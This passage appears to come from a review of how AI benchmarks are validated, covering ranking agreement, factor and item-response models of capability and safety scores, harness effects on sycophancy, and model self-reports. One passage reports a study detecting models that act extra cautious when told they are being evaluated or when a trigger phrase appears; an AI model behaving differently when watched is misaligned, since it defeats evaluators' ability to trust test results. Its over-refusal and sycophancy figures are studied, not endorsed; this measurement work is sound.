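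Δ varied sharply between uses. The found items preserved the ranking for some uses and partly reversed it for others. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top of a multiple-choice test fell almost to the bottom when they had to choose how a passage continued. Diddee and colleagues trace such reversals to three causes. The format or scoring rule may differ, as in the Hinduism example. Two tests may use the same name for different skills, such as "solving puzzles" for both counting coloured objects and helping somebody with a crossword. Or one test may require a short program while another requires the model to discuss an algorithm in a job interview.

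Some reversals may have occurred because the found items weren't relevant enough. For these uses, the practitioners gave the items an average relevance of only 0.58, and the comparison included any use that scored at least 0.5 ("partially relevant"). Even when the items are relevant, Δ shows only whether the choice of test items matters, not which ranking is right for the buyer. If the choice does matter, the buyer can read both sets and decide which is more like its own work. The hospital could search for messages with missing details and, if its shortlisted systems rank differently on them, test that kind of message more thoroughly.

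### Agreement between benchmarks and agreement with use

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the ImageNot and train-before-test studies, has made the strongest recent case that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Scores depend on details such as how many workers approved a photograph, but the order of models has often stayed the same despite large changes in the data. The order has not held for language models. Hardt and his co-authors attribute this to some models being better prepared for a given test than others, and they propose training every model on the same task data before testing it.

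They also argue against simply picking the benchmark closest to the buyer's use. Benchmarks meant to measure the same skill give conflicting results when models are tested as released, so it isn't clear which one to pick. No benchmark matches an application exactly, so the buyer has to generalise anyway. Companies also often adapt a model before deploying it, so how well it can perform after adaptation matters more than its score at release.

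*Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to prove that, in its model of current benchmarks, developers competing for rank never reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by underlying quality.

The main objection is that all this evidence compares benchmarks with other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their consistent rankings should extend to practitioners' own cases, but they don't test this. Their 24 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and their rankings could agree because of shared features such as that format. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that rankings carry over. It finds that models typically move six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks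 and downstream tasks, and that few models are in the top three on both. It doesn't give the models equal preparation before testing, though, so Hardt could reply that its results show the problem his method is meant to solve.

When two benchmarks mostly agree, a buyer who has checked one against actual use can estimate how often the other is wrong. Suppose they order 12% of pairs of systems differently, the figure after equal fine-tuning. On the other 88%, they either both match the order in use or both get it wrong. So if the first benchmark misorders 40% of pairs, the second must misorder between 28% and 52%. If the first misorders only 5%, the second misorders at most 17%. If neither has been checked, both can be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

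*Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges the same gap in its proposal. All three of its tests stay within one family of benchmarks, and it has no data on outcomes such as how often operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises. A developer choosing which model to fine-tune can reasonably rely on Hardt's evidence, but the hospital can't, because it is buying a finished system and worries about missing warnings, which a multiple-choice score doesn't count. The hospital needs to check the ranking against real messages at least once, much as engineers check a simulator's ranking against physical trials.

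## Testing correlations among behaviours across systems

A ranking covers one behaviour at a time, but the hospital is concerned with two at once, wrong answers and missing warnings. One way to study how behaviours are related is to score many systems on several tests and see which scores rise and fall together. Psychologists have checked tests of people this way since the 1950s, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

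### Predicting the correlations first

In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test of a construct by whether its scores correlate with other measures as the nomological network predicts. For a test of caution, the hospital might predict that cautious systems ask for missing details more often, and that caution is unrelated to skill at algebra. If the scores contradict a prediction, the test, the theory or both are wrong.

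Two tests may correlate as predicted merely because they have the same format. For example, some systems may be good at multiple-choice questions on any subject. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore suggested measuring each trait by several methods and setting out all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses invented figures for two traits, medical knowledge and caution. Multiple-choice exams measure both traits, and nurses rate both from the systems' open-ended replies.

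| | Knowledge, exam | Caution, exam | Knowledge, nurses | Caution, nurses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, exam | (0.90) | | | |
| Caution, exam | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Knowledge, nurses | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Caution, nurses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation between a measure and a repeat of itself. The two knowledge measures correlate at 0.70 even though they use different methods, and neither correlates that strongly with any measure of caution. The two caution measures correlate at only 0.30, less than the two exams (0.60) or the nurses' two ratings (0.40). A system's score on the caution exam therefore predicts its knowledge exam score better than it predicts how cautious nurses find it.

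Random error explains little of this. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects it for random error. The corrected correlation for caution is 0.30/√(0.80 × 0.80), or about 0.38, which is still low.

Knowledge and caution correlate at 0.60 when exams measure both, but only at 0.20 or 0.25 when the methods differ, so much of the apparent relation came from the shared format. Someone who had run only the exams would have concluded that knowledgeable systems are usually cautious too.

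### Fifty-six benchmarks

Existing benchmarks rarely fill such a matrix, because nobody designed them to cover every trait in every format. There are also hardly any validated benchmarks to compare new ones with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to existing benchmarks. They grouped 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias. They ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark, ranked the models on each benchmark, and computed Spearman's rho for every pair of benchmarks. If the concepts are sound, benchmarks of the same concept should agree strongly with one another and less strongly with the rest.

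Rankings from benchmarks of the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated, contrary to the first part of that prediction. Capability benchmarks often failed the second part, because their rankings agreed about as well across concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within one. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept, much as the two invented exams did.

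Weak agreement between two refusal benchmarks doesn't show that either is flawed, because they may both be good tests of different kinds of request. Desai and colleagues accept this. They chose the concept labels themselves, from short phrases in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Whether or not either benchmark is flawed, a buyer can't infer much from a model's good score on one about its score on the other, let alone about how it will handle patients' messages. The study left out conversations of more than one turn and anything that needs human graders, so more realistic tests might agree better.

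The study singles out BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. TecnoAndroid, an Italian news site, gives an example of the kind of question it contains. John and Mary are on their way to the gym, and the system has to say who is stronger: John, Mary, or "we don't know". Nothing in the text indicates who is stronger, so only the last answer is right. Koyejo, a co-author of the study, objects that a biased system can spot the trap and pass by choosing the neutral answer, while an unbiased system that misreads the question gets labelled as biased. The correlations fit his account, since rankings on BBQ accuracy agree more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

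The correlations alone wouldn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning. If the other bias benchmarks disagree among themselves, BBQ can't agree with all of them, and it would look out of place even if it were the best of the group. Systems that reason better might also really be less biased. Koyejo's argument is more convincing because it rests on how the questions work. Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 such questions right. One makes all 20 of its errors in the direction of the stereotype, and the other makes 10 in each direction. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first looks biased.

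### Building tests from a theory

Desai and colleagues had to guess after the fact what each benchmark was for. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) wants researchers to write the theory first. He proposes four steps and uses reasoning as his example.

1. Define the network. State which tasks make up the capability, how much each one counts, and how the capability relates to others. Freiesleben borrows from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential account of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
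2. Build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Check that the items represent the task and that the models didn't see them in training. Independently built benchmarks of the same task should agree, and a score meant to stand in for some real-world skill should predict it.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for each capability, compute it for many models, and compare the correlations with those that the network predicts.
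4. Resolve any conflict by changing the benchmarks or the network, then repeat the checks.

A benchmark that survives measures reasoning only relative to the network. Somebody with a different network has a different conception of reasoning.

The last step, interpreting the result, is the hardest, because a failed prediction doesn't show whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since machine learning has little experience in validating its tests. That seems fair for now, but researchers who attribute every failed prediction to the benchmark could keep a theory even if it were wrong.

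Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, so correlations are never enough. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because nobody has yet found anything inside them that clearly corresponds to reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores, which is close to the claim-centred view of Salaudeen and colleagues. Freiesleben objects that this leaves the meaning of "reasoning" unclear. His objection matters to a researcher who wants to know whether models reason, but much less to a hospital counting errors that came without a warning.

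There is no accepted theory of AI capabilities to supply the network, and Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is about people. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls it misguided to impose such theories on language models from the top down, because models improve predictably with size and their training data may include the test questions. He reports that in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort the leaderboard results of 591 models by abilities from this theory, but could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be unexpected under the theory.

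He replies that a mature human theory is the best place to start, and that researchers can revise it as results come in. People will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a benchmark's designers intend, so the tests should match that sense. Researchers can also give one model far more tests than they could give one person. This is a good defence of using the human vocabulary, but it gives no reason to expect the human correlations to hold in models. A buyer would rely on those correlations to predict one behaviour from another. The hospital needs only a much smaller network that links its test scores to its own outcomes, without a theory of intelligence.

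### Factors and the size of the model

Kearns prefers to look for the structure in the scores themselves. A latent factor model assumes that a few unobserved abilities produce many observed scores. For each system,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of benchmark scores, f the list of factor values, L the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor) and e the part that is specific to each benchmark, including noise. If two standardised scores depend on a single factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and their errors are unrelated, the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. Fitting the model means finding loadings that reproduce all the observed correlations as closely as possible. In an exploratory analysis every loading is free. In a confirmatory one, the researcher sets some loadings to zero beforehand, so the data can refute the theory.

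As with the benchmark rankings after equal fine-tuning, tests may agree largely because larger models do better on all of them. The partial correlation estimates what remains when a third quantity is held fixed:

r₁₂·ₛ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)).

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.9 with size. Then

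r₁₂·ₛ = (0.8 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05.

If the relations are linear, the two scores would be almost unrelated among models of similar size. A buyer choosing among such models would learn almost nothing about one score from the other.

Kearns analysed scores for 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

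Kearns's structured capabilities model adds network size to the factor model. Each capability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the scores depend on the capabilities, with some error. Kearns also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near 100%. The table compares his model with an ordinary factor model on the same transformed scores.

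| Measure of fit | Factors only | Factors that depend on size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

The ordinary factor model does slightly better than the structured model on CFI and RMSEA, which measure how well a model reproduces the correlations. Kearns bases his case for the structured model on its better results on AIC, which rewards fit but penalises extra parameters, and on a similar index. Part of that advantage may come from extra information, since the structured model uses the size of each system and the factor model doesn't.

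Kearns also argues that earlier studies mistook size for a general ability. When he fitted an ordinary factor model to the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In his structured model, the two largest factors account for 41% and 36%. But the ordinary model gives almost the same split (41% and 37%) once the scores are transformed, without any information about size. The S-shaped curve therefore appears to have broken up the dominant factor. Although the structured model includes size as a separate term, its factors are still closely related to size, which accounts for between 38% and 55% of the variation in the three largest.

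The other rival method, from Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, summarises a model's scores as a few weighted sums, called principal components, without allowing for error. Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its lead over the principal components isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that lead comes from a single task.

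Researchers therefore have good reason to control for size before interpreting a correlation between two benchmarks, but not yet to prefer this particular model. The tasks are also all multiple-choice, and none measures safety.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

The largest of these score tables comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. It covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but public sources supplied only 2,604 of its 11,172 scores. The paper's method, BenchPress, predicts the rest from each model's average level and each benchmark's average difficulty, plus a correction based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

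Two numbers are enough because the scores overlap so much. The main pattern in the completed table is general capability, on which all 133 benchmarks load in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. The predictions also preserve much of the order of the models. When at least one of two models' scores on a benchmark was hidden, the typical accuracy in predicting which model scored higher was 83.8%, rising to 92.1% when their true scores differed by five points or more. A buyer who relied on these predictions to choose between close competitors would therefore often choose the wrong one.

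One experiment in the paper bears on discriminant validity. Predictions got worse when the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target were removed, as one would expect, but removing all benchmarks from the target's own category, such as mathematics, made no detectable difference. Desai and colleagues also found that the labels on capability benchmarks did little to show which tests belong together.

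The scores also reflect differences in testing, because the developers and outside testers who produced them used different prompts and harnesses. The paper notes that changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than five points, which is larger than the typical prediction error. BenchPress therefore predicts the score somebody would probably publish rather than the one the hospital would measure in its own harness.

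Like the agreement between rankings, these predictions compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks. The 133 benchmarks could predict one another just as well even if none of them could predict how often a system omits warnings on a real ward, so the table isn't evidence about how systems behave in deployment.

Even when somebody has checked one benchmark against use, the result carries over to others only loosely. A partial correlation can't go beyond −1 or 1, so the formula above also limits the correlation between a second benchmark and use:

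r₁₂r₁ᵤ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁ᵤ²)) ≤ r₂ᵤ ≤ r₁₂r₁ᵤ + √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁ᵤ²)),

where u is the outcome in use. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the checked one correlates at 0.6 with use, the other's correlation with use could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Agreement among benchmarks and success at prediction can also come apart in practice, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports for benchmarks of economically valuable work.

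*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* says that a benchmark whose scores can be predicted can still be worth running, because the results show where a model fails and how it performs on new kinds of data.

### Three factors in safety scores

Capability scores mostly rise together, but safety scores don't. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory treats each answer as a contest between a model and an item. In the version they used, the probability that a model passes an item is

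P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take an item with b = 0. If a = 1, a model with θ = 1 passes 73% of the time and one with θ = −1 passes 27% of the time. If a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much more informative. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark counts as safe or correct.

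Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a single ability score for each model on each benchmark, then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | How those benchmarks score replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | A language model judges the reply |
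| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model, a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for set phrases |

There is strong evidence that safety is more than one trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and its scores correlate with those two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging all three into a safety score would count strictness, the tendency to refuse, twice and then partly cancel it. Strictness is also almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

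The case for exactly these three factors is weaker. Two of them rest on only two benchmarks each, and another common way of counting factors gives two. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* names the factors by eye, and the researchers write in their own summary that the names need more validation.

AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which together define "contextual harm", may group together because they are scored the same way, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske worried about. The last column of the table shows that they are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching replies for set phrases. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may both measure how models respond to context, or some models may phrase their refusals in ways that the program misses. Scoring the same AdvBench replies with a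 language model and repeating the analysis would help to distinguish these explanations.

Selection could also affect the correlations. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. If a company withholds models that both comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, the two behaviours will look more like a trade-off among released models than among all trained models.

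Item response models can also be used to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues pool the answers to both, hide a fifth of them, and predict whether each hidden answer is right. They do this twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability per model for each benchmark. They then compare the AUC of the predictions, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict no better, a single ability describes performance on both benchmarks just as well. They treat a poor result as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, since a sound benchmark may deliberately cover several things.

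The same approach works for single items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a check for differential item functioning, which compares models from different developers with the same estimated ability. If one developer's models still pass an item more often, the item probably measures something besides harmful refusal. Translated safety tests may have a similar problem. According to TecnoAndroid, a second Stanford study, due at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026 with the one on 56 benchmarks, examines attacks that fail in English but succeed in other languages. The model's defences may be weaker in those languages, or the translation may have changed the request. The researchers propose splitting the score into the model's general robustness, the difficulty of the request and the gap between languages.

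### Across systems and inside one system

Every correlation so far compares systems with one another, and it need not hold within any one system. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

An invented example shows what this means for the hospital. Three systems answer the same number of messages.

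| System | Wrong answers | Missing warnings | Unwarned errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 0% |

Across the systems, the rates of wrong answers and missing warnings correlate perfectly, even though the two failures never occur together. In every system, each wrong answer carries a warning. The same rates would also fit unwarned error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the highest that the Fréchet bounds allow.

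The reason is that covariance, the quantity that a correlation standardises, has two separate parts. For messages pooled from all the systems,

total covariance = covariance between the systems' rates + average covariance within systems.

For two failures in one system, the covariance is j − pq, where p and q are their separate rates and j is the rate at which they occur together. In the table j is always 0, so the covariances are −0.02, −0.06 and −0.12, with an average of about −0.067. Adding the covariance between the systems' rates, about +0.007, gives a total of −0.06. A study that records only each system's overall rates can be used to calculate only the positive part of this total.

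Data from many systems can still help evaluate a single one by showing which patterns of answers are unusual. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones stands out even when its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, they caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. The check worked less well when the model was extra cautious on every item, because its answers then looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Models trained to hide such behaviour would probably be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

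The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones also comes from comparing 134 different models, so it doesn't show that a stricter prompt would make the hospital's own system turn away more patients with harmless questions. The models differ in training, developer and size, and any of these differences could produce the correlation. Similarly, the near-zero correlation between strictness and truthfulness doesn't guarantee that a stricter prompt would leave the truthfulness of the system's answers unchanged. To find out, the hospital would have to change the prompt on its own system and measure these behaviours before and after.

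## Testing relations within one system and under changed conditions

When the hospital measures its system before and after changing a prompt, it gets two sets of failure rates. To find out whether the behaviours still occur together in the same way, it also has to record which of them appear in the same reply and compare the whole pattern with a reference, such as the pattern in a pilot on the ward or in nurses' replies to the same messages.

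### Comparing two patterns of behaviour

Take three things that can go wrong in a reply: a wrong answer, a missing warning, and no question about something the patient left out. The hospital runs its test messages through the system many times, treats each reply as one case, and counts how often each behaviour and each pair of behaviours occurs. If two behaviours have rates p and q and occur together at rate j, their correlation is

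r = (j − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The correlations for all pairs make up a similarity matrix. The table lists the entries of two such matrices, with invented figures.

| Pair of behaviours | Correlation on the test | Correlation in the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer, missing warning | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, no question asked | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Missing warning, no question asked | 0.1 | 0.4 |

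Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two patterns through their distances. One can convert each correlation r into a distance, 1 − r, and compute Spearman's rho between the two lists of distances. The distances are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on the test and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 in the pilot. They have the same rank order in both lists, so rho is 1.

The apparent perfect agreement can hide differences in the strength of the relations, because RSA compares only their order. If 20% of answers are wrong and 30% lack a warning in both settings, solving the formula for j gives unwarned errors on 2.3% of messages in the test and 7.8% in the pilot. A hospital concerned about unwarned errors should therefore compare the joint rates themselves. Three distances also have only six possible orders, so two unrelated patterns would match perfectly one time in six. Ten behaviours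 give 45 distances and a much stricter test.

Procrustes alignment works with positions instead of distances. It needs a map of each pattern, in which every behaviour is a point and similar behaviours lie close together. The axes of such a map are arbitrary, so the method first turns or reflects one map to fit the other as closely as possible. If the rows of H are the points of the reference and the rows of M those of the system, it finds

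R* = the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖HR − M‖,

and the similarity φ is the correlation between the coordinates in HR* and those in M.

Suppose the three behaviours lie at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the reference. If the system's map is the same triangle rotated by 90 degrees, φ is 1. If the system's map has the first two behaviours swapped, φ is still 0.90, because a reflection mostly realigns the two maps. RSA gives −0.5 for the same pair of maps. A high φ from a handful of behaviours is therefore weak evidence, and shuffling the labels helps show what φ would be by chance.

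### Moral priorities in people and models

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* to ask whether language models organise moral values as people do. They used Q methodology, in which each participant sorts the same statements into columns with a fixed number of places, so nobody can rate everything as important. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight places in each of the highest and lowest columns.

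The researchers used a factor analysis that groups people rather than statements and found three shared viewpoints, which they called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each statement has three coordinates, its place in each viewpoint, and these coordinates form the human map.

Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). This gave 240 rankings, and a program sorted each one into the nine columns. Each model's map came from the three main directions in which its ten sorts varied. The table gives some of the results at temperature 0.

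| Model | Correlation between repeated sorts | Procrustes φ with people | RSA ρ with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

No model came close to the human map, and newer models did no better than older ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro had almost no structural agreement with people, even though it gave nearly the same sort every time. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the sorts varied too little to yield three directions. Zheng and colleagues report the geometry as undefined in those cases and warn against treating an undefined result as high or low alignment.

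The undefined cases point to a problem with the comparison. The human map comes from different people's viewpoints, while each model's map comes from the differences between repeats of one prompt. A model with firm and perfectly human priorities would give the same sort every time, so it would have no map. A low φ may therefore mean only that a model's random variation doesn't resemble the disagreements among people. By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of 140 points, spread evenly in three dimensions, would have a φ of about 0.1 by chance, and several of the models score about that or less.

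Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, between each model's average sort and the three human viewpoints. The correlation with the best-matching viewpoint had a median of 0.14 across all conditions and never exceeded 0.33. It also predicted structure poorly, correlating at −0.41 with φ and 0.19 with the RSA result. They conclude that the maps contain information that average priorities miss. They may be right, but the link would also be weak if the maps mostly recorded noise between repeats.

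Paraphrasing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.1's sorts. With three repeats per wording, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. To tell whether a new harness has changed a system's priorities, researchers first need to measure how much a harmless paraphrase changes them. The study doesn't test whether a structural mismatch predicts harmful behaviour and leaves that question to future work.

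### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers and companies now use language models to stand in for survey respondents. They give the model a short profile, such as a person's age, job and politics, and ask it to answer as that person would. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways the model's answers can match human ones: in their averages, in their spread, in how they shift with wording and question order, and in their correlations with one another. Validation studies have mostly checked single questions, although most uses of surveys concern how the answers relate.

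Two studies from 2026 suggest that matching people's answers to single questions isn't enough. According to Kutzner and colleagues, Barrie and Cerina found that simulated respondents distort the correlations within people's belief systems even when the answers to each question look acceptable. Choi and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerate the link between believing a piece of misinformation and intending to share it. The simulated answers also depended too much on attitudes and too little on people's social networks, which explain most of the association in human data.

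This could mislead someone. Suppose 40% of people in a survey believe a false rumour and 30% would share it, and the simulated sample reproduces both figures exactly.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believe the rumour | 40% | 40% |
| Would share it | 30% | 30% |
| Would share it, among believers | 45% | 75% |
| Would share it, among the rest | 20% | 0% |

A campaign aims to halve the number of believers. If people who stop believing then share as often as other non-believers, sharing among people would fall from 30% to 25%. The simulated sample matched both of the original answers, but it predicts a fall from 30% to 15%, which is three times as large.

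Kutzner and colleagues would count a structure as a failure if it were either tidier or looser than the human one. They also point out that the human reference varies. In a 1991 study, people's answers about life in general and about one part of their lives correlated at 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A fair comparison therefore needs a range for the human correlation, measured in the same format.

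The problem can enter a hospital's test through simulated patients. A simulator might get the right share of anxious patients and the right share of messages with missing details, yet be wrong about how often anxious patients leave details out. The test would then have too many or too few messages that are both anxious and incomplete, which are the hardest ones. Even getting these relations right may not be enough. Kutzner and colleagues predict that doing so will be at most weakly related to how well simulated respondents predict what people do. Nobody has tested that prediction yet, and Kutzner and colleagues know of no validation of simulated samples against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

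### What a model reports about itself

People often fail to do what they tell a survey they will do, and there is no reason to assume that a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour any better. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists this "behavioral-report disconnect" among the threats to validity. In Lin's hypothetical example, a model scores high on questions about conscientiousness but is no more accurate at its tasks and no better at keeping to simulated deadlines.

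There is more direct evidence that the questionnaire answers are unstable, and a model's answers can't all describe how it behaves if they contradict one another. Lin cites a 2025 study by Sühr and colleagues in which models could agree both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In another, Oh and Demberg changed the labels of two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed.

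A questionnaire may also look more coherent than it should. Lin notes that training can make models favour agreeable or socially desirable answers to almost any question. This raises the correlations among the questions, which inflates a standard measure of reliability. A similarity matrix built from such answers would mostly reflect this tendency.

Suppose the hospital's system, when asked, says that it always warns patients to see a doctor. The hospital could ask it the same question under twenty different prompts and count the warnings it gives to patients under each. If the system doesn't give more warnings under the prompts where it claims to warn more often, its claims are useless for choosing a prompt. Even if it does, the hospital still has to count warnings to know how many are missing.

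### One harness with opposite effects

The formula B = f(M, S, C) does not specify how strongly the model and the harness interact, and the small accompanying experiment had only 12 questions per cell. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides much more data. The study preregistered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It tested six models in four configurations on four safety benchmarks and collected 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 were usable.

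In the first configuration, the model received each question directly. In the second, it could reason and use simple tools in a loop before answering. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, which the model answered separately before combining the results.

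On average, the reasoning loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. But the effects differed greatly between models, most clearly on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table gives the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's stated views.

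| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

On the same 500 questions, the same harness made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less. The size of this interaction between model and harness is a difference between differences:

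(32.2 − 49.0) − (29.8 − 11.0) = −16.8 − 18.8 = −35.6 points.

Without an interaction, this would be zero apart from noise. Noise is larger for an interaction than for a single comparison because four measured rates contribute to it. With about 500 answers per cell, the margin of error is about 8 points if the answers are independent, so the gap between Opus and Llama is real, but an interaction of 4 points could easily be noise.

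When a harness interacts with the model, measuring its effect once and applying it to every model gives wrong predictions. The average change in the table is +0.4 points. Adding that to the direct scores predicts 49.4% for Opus and 11.4% for Llama, which is wrong by 17 and 18 points. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because under any increasing function of the score Opus still falls and Llama still rises, so the two effects can't be equal.

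The models' ranking also changes, with three of the ten pairs reversing order (Kendall's tau = 0.4). A buyer who picked Opus from the direct scores and deployed it with map-reduce would get 32.2%, whereas GPT-5.2 would have given 45.8%, so the top-choice regret is 13.6 points.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The harness can still matter for particular models and benchmarks, because the 0.5% measures its average effect across all of them, and opposite effects cancel in an average.

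For example, the critic's small average effect hides a poor trade-off. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage leaves open, where the system should withhold judgement. But it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage answers.

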